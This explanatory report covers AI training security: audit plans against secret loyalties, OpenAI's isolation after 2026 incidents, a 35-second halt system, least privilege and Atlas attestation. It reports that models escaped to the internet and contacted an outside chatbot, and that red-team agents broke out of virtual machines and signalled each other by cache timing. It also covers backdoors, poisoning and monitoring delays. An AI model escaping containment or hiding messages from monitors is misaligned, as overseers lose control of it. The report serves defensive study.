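| Plan A | Audits the finished model, stops anyone from swapping it for another, and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
| Plan B | Audits the model and prevents swapping |
| Plan C | Only audits the model |

Under Plan A, auditors can remove suspicious data before training and use the rest to decide what to test for afterwards. Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage under this plan. It doubts that Plan B will be enough in the long run, because under that plan an attacker could add data that nobody recorded. It still gives Plan B the largest share of its proposed research effort, about 55%, because companies may have to rely on it if very capable AI arrives soon.

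In a January 2026 note, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger's audits failed to catch a narrow secret loyalty, which weakens that guess. However, they tested small open models with simple audits, and a frontier company could spend far more on each model. Forethought also thinks poisoning could be catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research, which gives companies some time to prepare.

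Forethought suspects that frontier companies were still at Plan C when it published the agenda. Under Plan C, even a perfect audit would leave a gap, because it covers only the copy that the auditors tested. Someone who replaced the stored file after the audit, in the way Hawkins's testers did, would deploy a model that no auditor had seen. Better audits cannot fix this, and Forethought treats it as purely a problem of information security.

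## Protecting the training environment

Even a perfect audit cannot rule out that the model is swapped later, so a company has to know what went into its model and that the model it deploys is the one it trained and tested. Most companies approach this by limiting who and what can access a model in training. OpenAI has published a good deal about its restrictions, largely because its models got past them in July and September 2026. Researchers have also proposed a chain of signed records that an outsider could check.

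### How OpenAI cut training off from the internet

After models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped every job in its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models and describes a network designed so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

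About a month later, on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access anyway and contacted an outside chatbot. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's account, attributes this to a faulty configuration of DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

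Even a closed cluster tends to stay connected to a few outside services, for instance to record measurements, collect logs and check logins. OpenAI kept some of these connections after July, then had AI agents attack its own systems. The agents found flaws that gave them some internet access in almost every one of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

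OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind barriers described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each model runs in a sandbox that limits what it may do. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, separates the job from the physical computer underneath, and network and cloud perimeters isolate the whole cluster. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models that need to learn browsing use an "offline world" of stored web pages. The attacking agents still found ways out of the virtual machines, and found they could pass messages to one another by timing how fast a processor's cache returned data. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now watches for agents that try to collaborate.

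#### The 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced on 9 November, that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identifier. When the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the identifier is still valid. If a monitoring system has cancelled it, the request fails. The delay occurs because the software briefly reuses recent results instead of checking every request.

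OpenAI put the switch there because research code changes constantly, while only a few programs run the models. The job's own program may therefore keep running, but without a model directing it. If Control Room fails, every request fails too. This protects containment but reduces availability, since anyone who could disable Control Room would halt much of OpenAI's research.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody, or some program, decides to stop the job. The time a misbehaving model has is

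$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}}.$$

In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the job unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The 35 seconds needed to halt the job bring the total to just over an hour and make up about 1% of it. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that in the September escape, monitors detected the attempt in about a quarter of an hour, but the run continued for more than two hours. A faster off switch would have saved little of that time unless someone had decided to use it sooner.

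Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to what the monitored models use to generate output, so a job that uses 1,000 processors to generate output would need about 200 more for monitoring.

Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, describes a fully rigorous safety case as a goal, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

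#### What an insider could still do

These measures are aimed at a model that tries to escape, but they would also hinder some of the outside attackers described earlier. The credential stealer in PyTorch Lightning could not have sent out the credentials it stole, and the ShadowRay gangs could not have submitted jobs from the internet. The measures would also make it harder to copy the weights out.

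Barriers against outsiders do not stop an employee who can log in to the cluster. Cutting off the internet would not have prevented Tian Keyu from stopping a colleague's jobs at ByteDance, and it would not prevent someone from adding a hidden loss term to the training code or 250 poisoned documents to the data. Control Room helps little here because it controls requests for a model's output. Pretraining mostly uses existing text and makes few such requests, so a poisoned pretraining run could finish without making one that Control Room would refuse.

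The isolation also ends when training does. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, they can give it access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, and the company relies more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour. A backdoor planted during training would still be in the model at that point.

OpenAI says it has dedicated insider-risk programmes. It has also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when it is not using them.

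### Giving each job only the access it needs

Reducing standing privileges is one application of least privilege, the principle that each person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. A training job needs to read its dataset. It does not need to change the dataset, read the company's other records or touch the model that customers are using. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from a US research organisation, recommends least privilege for repositories and training environments, and separating the training environment from other systems. For the insurer's fraud detector, the permissions might be:

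| Program | Claims dataset | Training code | Folder for this run | Model registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Write | None | None | None |
| Training job | Read | Read | Write | None |
| Release program | None | None | Read | Write |
| Fraud-scoring service | None | None | None | Read |

If the malicious version of Lightning had run in this training job, the attacker could have stolen the claims and corrupted the run. But the stolen credential would not have given access to the registry, so the model version in use would not have changed. In IBM's Azure ML scenario, by contrast, one data scientist's account was enough to download a model, alter it and upload it again. Under the scheme in the table, staff would start these programs without having the programs' permissions themselves.

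Least privilege cannot remove a permission that the training job needs. The job has to write the model weights, so anyone who controls its code can determine what weights it writes.

RAND also advises companies to watch the training loss for anomalies that may reveal poisoning or an embedded backdoor. This should catch crude sabotage. It is much less likely to catch a backdoor, because a few hundred poisoned documents are such a small share of a large model's training text that ordinary fluctuations would hide any effect on the average loss.

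#### Requiring a second person

Teams usually protect code by requiring a second person to approve each change before the cluster will run it. IBM's testers edited a project file with a stolen token. Under this rule, their edit would have needed approval from a colleague who had no reason to expect it. An attacker would need a second credential, an accomplice, or a change that looks innocent.

A malicious change could plausibly look innocent, since the blind backdoor needs only a few extra calculations in the loss function. The rule also covers only changes that pass through the repository, so it would miss changes to installed libraries like those alleged at ByteDance. To prevent those, a company also has to build its containers from approved code and set the cluster to run only those containers.

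Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring several people to approve model releases and changes to datasets and data filters. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider has to get about 250,000 into the raw data for 250 to survive, but someone who has read the filter may be able to write 250 that all pass. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest periodically planting known bad samples to check whether the filter still catches them.

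Banerjee and Aarne propose splitting the filters among teams so that no insider understands all of them. They acknowledge that this may make the filters worse and that it gives more power to the few people who do see everything. Senior executives are a harder problem because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne rate an attack by insiders as moderately likely and one by a state as the most likely, but the two overlap when a state recruits an employee.

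### What signatures and attestation prove

Permissions and approvals are meant to prevent tampering, and file signatures are the simplest way for a company to check whether they worked. The signer computes the digest $H(W)$ of a file $W$ and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later recompute the digest and check it against the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project does this for machine learning models.

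A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with the key signed it. If IBM's testers had replaced a signed model, a server that checked signatures would have refused to load it. But a model that had a backdoor when the company signed it would also have a valid signature. A signature can be trusted only if its key is secret, as the flaws in Amazon's software kit showed.

Hardware attestation lets a customer check which program ran. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read. As the software loads, the processor computes digests of it and signs them with a key that the software cannot change. The customer can compare these digests with those of the expected program. Running work this way on someone else's machines is called confidential computing.

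A trusted execution environment protects a program from the computer's owner, whereas a sandbox like OpenAI's protects the computer from the program running inside it. An insurer that rents machines would want a trusted execution environment, and a company worried about its own model escaping would want a sandbox.

Attestation proves which program ran and on what type of machine. It does not check whether the program is safe, so it will still succeed if the expected program contains a hidden loss term.

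### Following the fraud detector through Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel, 2025) combines signatures and attestation into a record of a model's whole history. The design is for companies that rent machines or take data and models from others. It would apply, for example, if the insurer trained version 7 of its fraud detector on a cloud provider's machines.

Atlas begins when the insurer prepares its 15,420 claims. A program called the attestation client computes a digest of the raw files and another of the cleaned dataset, notes what the preparation did, and signs the result. This is the first record, $r_1$. Before training starts, the client checks that the dataset still matches the digest in $r_1$ and that the machine is running the expected software. The training code runs inside a trusted execution environment. When it finishes, the client signs a second record,

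$$r_2 = \operatorname{Sign}_K\big(H(D),\ H(C),\ M,\ H(r_1),\ H(W)\big),$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $C$ the training code, $M$ the processor's measurements of the machine and its software, and $W$ the finished weights. The key $K$ is created inside the protected environment. Because $r_2$ contains the digest of $r_1$, nobody can later substitute a different history for the data without breaking the chain. Evaluation and deployment add further records in the same way.

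The client sends the records to a transparency log, a list that accepts additions but no changes. The log combines the records' digests in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one digest remains. Altering any old record would change that last digest. Confirming that a given record is in a log of a million takes only about 20 digests.

At the end, a verifier can be the insurer, a regulator or a customer. The verifier checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the file for version 7 matches the digest known to be good. Next come the measurements, which should show that the training ran on the expected software, and then the earlier records, as far back as the verifier's policy requires. A regulator could do all this without seeing a single customer's claim. Set against the attacks in earlier sections, the checks would give these results:

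| What went wrong | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced the file behind version 7, as IBM's testers did | The file does not match its record |
| Someone altered PyTorch on the machine before the run | The software does not match the known good copy |
| The insurer had listed a malicious library release as good | Everything matches |
| An approved code change contained a hidden loss term | Everything matches |
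| Fraudulent claims went into the dataset labelled honest | Everything matches |
| A thief copied version 7 | Everything matches |

Inspecting a dataset more closely may not reveal that it has been poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it aimed to produce.

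The records are more useful once somebody has found the problem by other means. When the malicious Lightning releases became known on 30 April 2026, a company with such a log could have searched it for their digests and listed every model trained with them. Without one, staff have to work out from memory and scattered logs which machines had which version. If a batch of claims turns out to be fraudulent, the insurer can search the log in the same way to find the last version of the detector it can trust.

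#### Cost and gaps

In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%, mostly because of the time spent producing the records. Spoczynski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning Llama 2, an open language model, in trusted execution environments added less than 10% overhead. An 8% slowdown would add about $3,700 to $4,900 to the ten-day run on 64 rented A100 processors priced earlier, much less than the cost of a hijacked cluster.

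Atlas's test results may not hold for large training runs. The tests covered fine-tuning of BERT, which is a small language model, and of a model that ranks search results. Large runs do nearly all their computation on graphics processors spread over many machines. Atlas protects data on its way to a graphics processor, but the paper describes attesting those processors as an open problem and leaves coordination between many machines to future work.

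The design also assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that the people who run the log and carry out verification are honest. It excludes physical attacks on the machines and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. The cache trick that OpenAI's agents found was a side channel used for sending messages, so excluding side channels is a significant limitation. In the prototype, the verifier runs inside the same component as the client it is supposed to check. Spoczynski and colleagues argue from the design that Atlas is secure and do not report trying to break it.

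#### While the weights are still changing

Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model in training, unlike a finished one, has no stable digest to check against, because its digest changes after every step. They consider saving everything at each step, including the weights, the data batch and the random numbers, but expect this to need far too much storage. For the 13-billion-weight model in the poisoning experiments, one copy of the weights at two bytes each takes 26 gigabytes. If each step used 4 million tokens, the run would have 65,000 steps, and the weights alone would fill about 1.7 petabytes.

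Digests are much smaller, about 2 megabytes for all 65,000 steps. They would prove that nobody had altered a saved checkpoint afterwards, but not that each step was calculated honestly from the recorded data. Checking the calculation means repeating it, which works only if the run gives exactly the same result a second time. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into exactly repeatable training.

An auditor would not have to redo everything. If a run is divided into segments, an attacker tampers with a share $f$ of them and the auditor recomputes $k$ chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

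$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

If a tenth of the segments were affected, recomputing 20 segments chosen at random would give an 88% chance of checking at least one affected segment. An attacker who needs to alter only a few segments would probably go undetected.

### Whether tampering gets too little attention

RAND's best-known report on this subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), is about theft. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional opportunists, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth those hackers' top-priority operations. A company at the second level therefore should not expect to prevent theft by its own employees.

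Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies already have a strong commercial reason to keep their services running, and that RAND's levels give them a framework for preventing theft, though they have only partly implemented it. The two write that nobody has set out the threats to integrity, defined levels of protection or given concrete advice in the same way.

RAND's guidance on the development phase lists five controls for training. It includes data poisoning among the threats that four of them reduce, and model theft for only one. The entries are short, however, and a company can't use them to tell how much protection it has. RAND lists anonymising the data as a measure against poisoning, among other threats, but this would do little about a training example in which a fraudulent claim is labelled honest.

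Much of the protection against theft also prevents tampering, since an intruder who cannot get in can do neither. Limits on outgoing data, however, protect only against theft. At one megabyte a second, copying out the 26-gigabyte model would take more than seven hours, which gives the monitoring software a long time to detect it. The 250 poisoned documents total roughly 2 megabytes and would arrive within seconds as incoming traffic, which the limit does not cover. This supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that a company could do well against thieves and still have weak protection for its training data.

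They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison frontier models. They also warn that many of their measures would slow researchers down, which gives companies a reason to delay adopting them.

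## Compromise before, during and after training compared

Banerjee and Aarne's measures slow researchers down, so a company has to decide at which stage the delay is worth it. IBM's two publications give little guidance because they rank different stages first. A fairer comparison holds the harm constant and varies only the stage at which an attacker causes it.

Suppose a fraud ring owns a repair garage and wants an insurer's fraud detector to pass every claim that names the garage. The ring could do this through the claims the insurer collects, the program that trains the detector, the stored model file or the service that scores new claims.

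| Route | Access the ring needs | What the harm reaches | What could reveal it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected claims | Insurance policies, and claims that the insurer accepts as honest | Every model trained on those records | An odd number of claims from one garage | Find the bad records and retrain |
| Training program | A credential or an insider able to change the code | Every model the program trains | A review of the code | Restore the code and retrain every affected version |
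| Stored file | Write access to one folder | Every server that loads that version | The file no longer matches its digest | Restore the clean copy |
| Scoring service, by break-in | Control of the server | Claims scored on that server | Its answers differ from those of a clean copy | Rebuild the server |
| Scoring service, by altered claims | The ability to file a claim | Only claims written to get past it | Many near-identical claims | Add a rule or retrain |

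Filing claims gives the ring the least control, and the claims don't affect the model until its next retraining. Someone who can edit the training program chooses the trigger and how the model responds to it, and the garage needs no history of honest claims.

Replacing the stored file can do customers the same harm as tampering with training. The ring would have to prepare the altered weights itself, probably by copying the current file and training it further on its own claims. But the insurer can undo the swap in minutes if it has kept a clean copy, and a version 8 trained from scratch will not have the backdoor. If the insurer builds version 8 by training the altered version 7 further, the backdoor may survive.

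### The cost of training again

One reason to rank training first is that a training job reads the data, runs the code, writes the weights and often holds credentials for other systems. An intruder who controls the job can therefore steal or change nearly everything, while the other routes give access to less. *Towards Secure MLOps* calls its model development phase a critical point because attackers there can shape a system's behaviour at scale and for a long time. However, that phase includes data pipelines and model registries as well as training, so the judgement covers three of the routes above.

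The other part of the case is the cost of repair. This is trivial for the fraud detector, since training takes minutes, but large models cost far more to retrain. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on its language model V3 lists 2.788 million processor-hours for the final training run, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. At the $3 to $4 that Lumelsky and Elbaz used for ShadowRay, the same hours would cost $8.4 million to $11.2 million.

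DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so it is a poor estimate of the model's development cost. It is a much better estimate of the cost of repair, because a company that repeats a run already knows which settings work. The repeat would take about 57 days on the 2,048 processors DeepSeek used.

A company with a trustworthy checkpoint doesn't have to start over. If the run cost $C$ and the last clean checkpoint came after a fraction $q$ of it, the repair costs

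$$R = (1 - q)\,C.$$

If someone tampered with the code 70% of the way through a run like V3's, repair would cost about $1.7 million and take 17 days. Poisoned documents usually cost more to repair. When they are mixed into the training text at random, as Souly and colleagues did, the first one usually appears early, so hardly any checkpoint is clean and $q$ is close to zero. The company also has to assume $q = 0$ if it can't establish when the tampering began.

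Further training can be a cheaper repair if the developer knows which behaviour to correct. But neither method repairs copies that other people already have, so anyone who downloaded published weights keeps the fault until they replace the file.

### Harm that arrives with the data

Another reason to rank data collection first, besides Hawkins and Thompson's point about quality, is that an attacker may be able to change the data without entering any of the builder's systems.

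*Towards Secure MLOps* gives an example similar to the fraud detector. Attackers repeatedly submitted borderline malware samples to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files and shares them with security companies. Several commercial malware detectors learned from such files. According to the survey, the submissions could shift the detectors' boundary between harmful and harmless files, eventually letting new malware through. The attackers needed no password at any of the companies, and one set of submissions could affect several competing products, which a break-in at one company's training cluster would not do.

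The survey also cites experiments in which poisoning 0.01% of a dataset caused errors on chosen targets and left overall accuracy stable. In the insurer's dataset of 15,420 claims, 0.01% is only one or two claims, which would have little effect on a detector. As the 250-document experiment showed, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

An outsider's poisoned data may never reach the training set, and the attacker usually can't check the result until the model is in use. An attacker with write access to the training store can add the data directly. Compromises before and during training are hard to rank separately because the most reliable way to poison the data is from inside the training environment.

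### What a deployed model gives away

A finished model can be attacked in two ways just because it accepts input from untrusted users. One is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input until the model gets it wrong. Hawkins and Thompson give the example of a spammer who rewrites a message until the filter lets it through.

Take a simple detector that adds up points for suspicious features,

$$s = -2 + 1.5\,x_1 + 1.0\,x_2 + 1.2\,x_3, \qquad P(\text{fraud}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

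where $x_1$ is 1 for a policy less than a month old, $x_2$ is 1 if there is no police report and $x_3$ is 1 if the claim exceeds $10,000. Each is otherwise 0, and the insurer investigates any claim above 50%.

| The ring's claim | $s$ | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, no police report, over $10,000 | 1.7 | 85% |
| The same claim, cut to below $10,000 | 0.5 | 62% |
| The same smaller claim, with a police report | −0.5 | 38% |

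The third claim gets through, but the ring has given up part of the money and filed a false police report. With a backdoor, it could have submitted the original claim unchanged. Evasion needs much less access than tampering but usually pays less per claim. It is also harder to repair than the swapped file, because the weakness is in the model the insurer trained without tampering, so there is no clean copy to restore.

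*Towards Secure MLOps* describes an evasion attack in which fraudsters defeated the identity checks of ID.me, an identity verification service, and claimed government benefits they were not entitled to.

The other attack copies a model through its answers. Suppose the insurer's service returns the exact probability. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = s,$$

so every answer is a linear equation in the four unknown numbers, and four well-chosen claims are enough to recover them all. A claim with none of the suspicious features gives $s = -2$. Changing only the age of the policy gives $s = -0.5$, so that feature must be worth 1.5 points. A detector of this kind with $d$ inputs takes $d + 1$ queries. Neural networks and long series of trees take far more, and a service that returns only "fraud" or "honest" gives away much less each time.

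Copying a large language model takes a very large number of queries. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the answers to improve its own models, a method called distillation. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly three million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 850 per account.

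Copying a model through its answers takes a conspicuously large volume of queries and yields only training material for another model. A thief with read access to storage gets the original in one download and may leave only a few lines in a log. Copying through answers is therefore the weaker form of theft, but it needs no intrusion, and a company cannot rule it out without refusing to answer customers.

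### Thousands of services without a login

Deployed systems are also easy to find. In September 2026, Mysterium VPN published a scan that found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses at which an AI service answers) open to the internet. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login step before the service responds.

The scan counts exposed services, not attacks. Some owners may have meant their services to be public or may have put nothing of value behind them, and some services that load freely require a password for anything important. Mysterium VPN also sells privacy and security products. The total depends heavily on what a scan looks for. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that the security firms SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,000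 exposed machines for one program alone, Ollama, which runs language models on the user's own computer. Some of those machines were on home networks.

Requiring a login does not guarantee much security either. Wiz tested 3,074 exposed gateways running LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to AI providers, and 294 accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). In Wiz's tests, such a key exposed the owner's credentials for AI providers and could lead to access to the owner's cloud account.

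An attacker who gets into a service like this can change its answers without touching the model. In *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026), the security firm Intruder reported finding more than 90 open systems for building chatbots and agents where a visitor could have redirected traffic or altered responses. For the insurer, such an attack would belong in the break-in row of the table, though the fraud ring would not have needed a password.

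Attackers do look for these services. Decoys set up by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Because the targets were decoys, the sessions don't show how often attacks on real services succeed. One gang tested the services it found and resold access to them at a discount. Another campaign infected more than 3,400 servers with cryptocurrency miners, and most of those servers were apparently running vulnerable AI services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers*.

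Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day and $1 million in the worst case, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a German summary of a later Google report. The $1 million is about a fifth of what DeepSeek's final training run cost.

### Where the recorded attacks fall

*Towards Secure MLOps* sorts 29 attack techniques into three phases and illustrates most of them with an example from a real incident, a red-team exercise or an experiment. It also marks the techniques that ordinary IT systems face.

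| Phase in the survey | Techniques | With an example | Also found in ordinary IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and setup | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Model development and evaluation | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Operations | 14 | 11 | 2 |

Operations looks like the most exposed phase on this count. But the table counts a technique used once the same as one that criminals use every day, so it measures the variety of techniques and gives little indication of their frequency. The result also depends heavily on how the survey assigns attacks to phases. The survey classifies ShadowRay under operations, although Ray clusters train models as well as run them. It classifies a red-team exercise on Azure under design and setup because the testers began with compromised credentials, although they went on to corrupt a model's outputs and steal training data.

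The nine techniques under model development have six examples among them, none of which involved an intruder inside a company's training environment. Two were cases of public manipulation, one of the chatbot Tay and the other of VirusTotal. The other four were research or demonstrations, including PoisonGPT, an altered language model published by its makers to show that it could pass standard tests and still give false answers on chosen subjects.

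The survey misreports a figure for ShadowRay. It values the stolen data at more than $1 billion, but Oligo estimated that the compromised machines and computing power were worth almost $1 billion.

Google's threat analysts work from live investigations, so their report is a useful check on the survey. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that in one case attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both. In another, extortionists took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Hawkins and Thompson had listed extortion as a likely motive early in 2025.

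Infosecurity Magazine also reports that a Chinese state group has been targeting AI research at universities, medical institutions and military research centres in North America. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes thefts of computing power too. In one, an attacker with an exposed GitHub token rented graphics processors at the victim's expense.

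None of these three accounts describes an altered model. The thefts of models and code count as attacks on the training environment under Hawkins's broad definition, which includes storage and registries. These thefts breached confidentiality, but the accounts don't show whether the thieves entered while a model was still training. The accounts also don't break the cases down by stage, so Google's report can't be used to determine which stage attackers hit most.

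### Why tampering may be missing from the records

Victims notice theft for extortion because the thief has to tell them about it, and they can notice stolen computing power because it appears on a bill. A successful backdoor produces no demand or charge, so its victim may never have a reason to call an investigator.

A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose victims detect and report a share $p$ of tampering cases. The chance that $N$ cases leave no record at all is

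$$(1 - p)^N.$$

If the chance $p$ that a real case is recorded is 2%, there is about a 36% chance that none of 50 real cases would be recorded. If $p$ is 30%, the chance that none of ten cases would be recorded is less than 3%. Nobody has measured $p$. Finished models are hard to audit, which suggests that $p$ is low for well-made backdoors. Sabotage that crashes training runs is easier to notice, but former ByteDance interns say their teams took months to trace such crashes to a colleague.

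The lack of recorded tampering may also simply be because criminals after quick money, like the ShadowRay gangs, have little use for backdoors. States and insiders have more reason to tamper and are better at hiding it. The records don't show whether tampering is rare or goes unnoticed.

### Often attacked or badly damaged

"Most critical" can mean the stage that attackers hit most often or the one where a successful attack does the most damage. A security budget needs both, because the expected yearly loss at a stage is roughly

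$$\text{loss} = f \times d,$$

where $f$ is the number of successful attacks a year and $d$ the average damage. Say a company suffers 200 small abuses of its running service a year at $2,000 each, a loss of $400,000. If someone tampers with its training once in 20 years and the damage is $10 million, that comes to $500,000 a year, and training ranks first. If it happens once in 30 years, the figure is about $333,000 and the running service ranks first. The example numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real, because the order depends on how often tampering happens, which is the figure the records are worst at supplying.

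In recorded incidents, attackers mostly target running services, exposed clusters and credentials. The case for treating training as the most damaging stage to compromise is strongest for large models with many users, because one fault reaches every copy and a repeat run costs millions. A small insurer that can retrain its model in minutes would spend most on finding the poisoned claims records. Those records could hurt it more than an altered training program, which it can compare with a clean version in its repository.

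Many companies download a finished model or pay for access to one instead of training their own. A compromise of the provider's training stage can harm them, but they cannot secure that stage themselves. They can protect the model file they received, the credentials they use and the service they offer customers.
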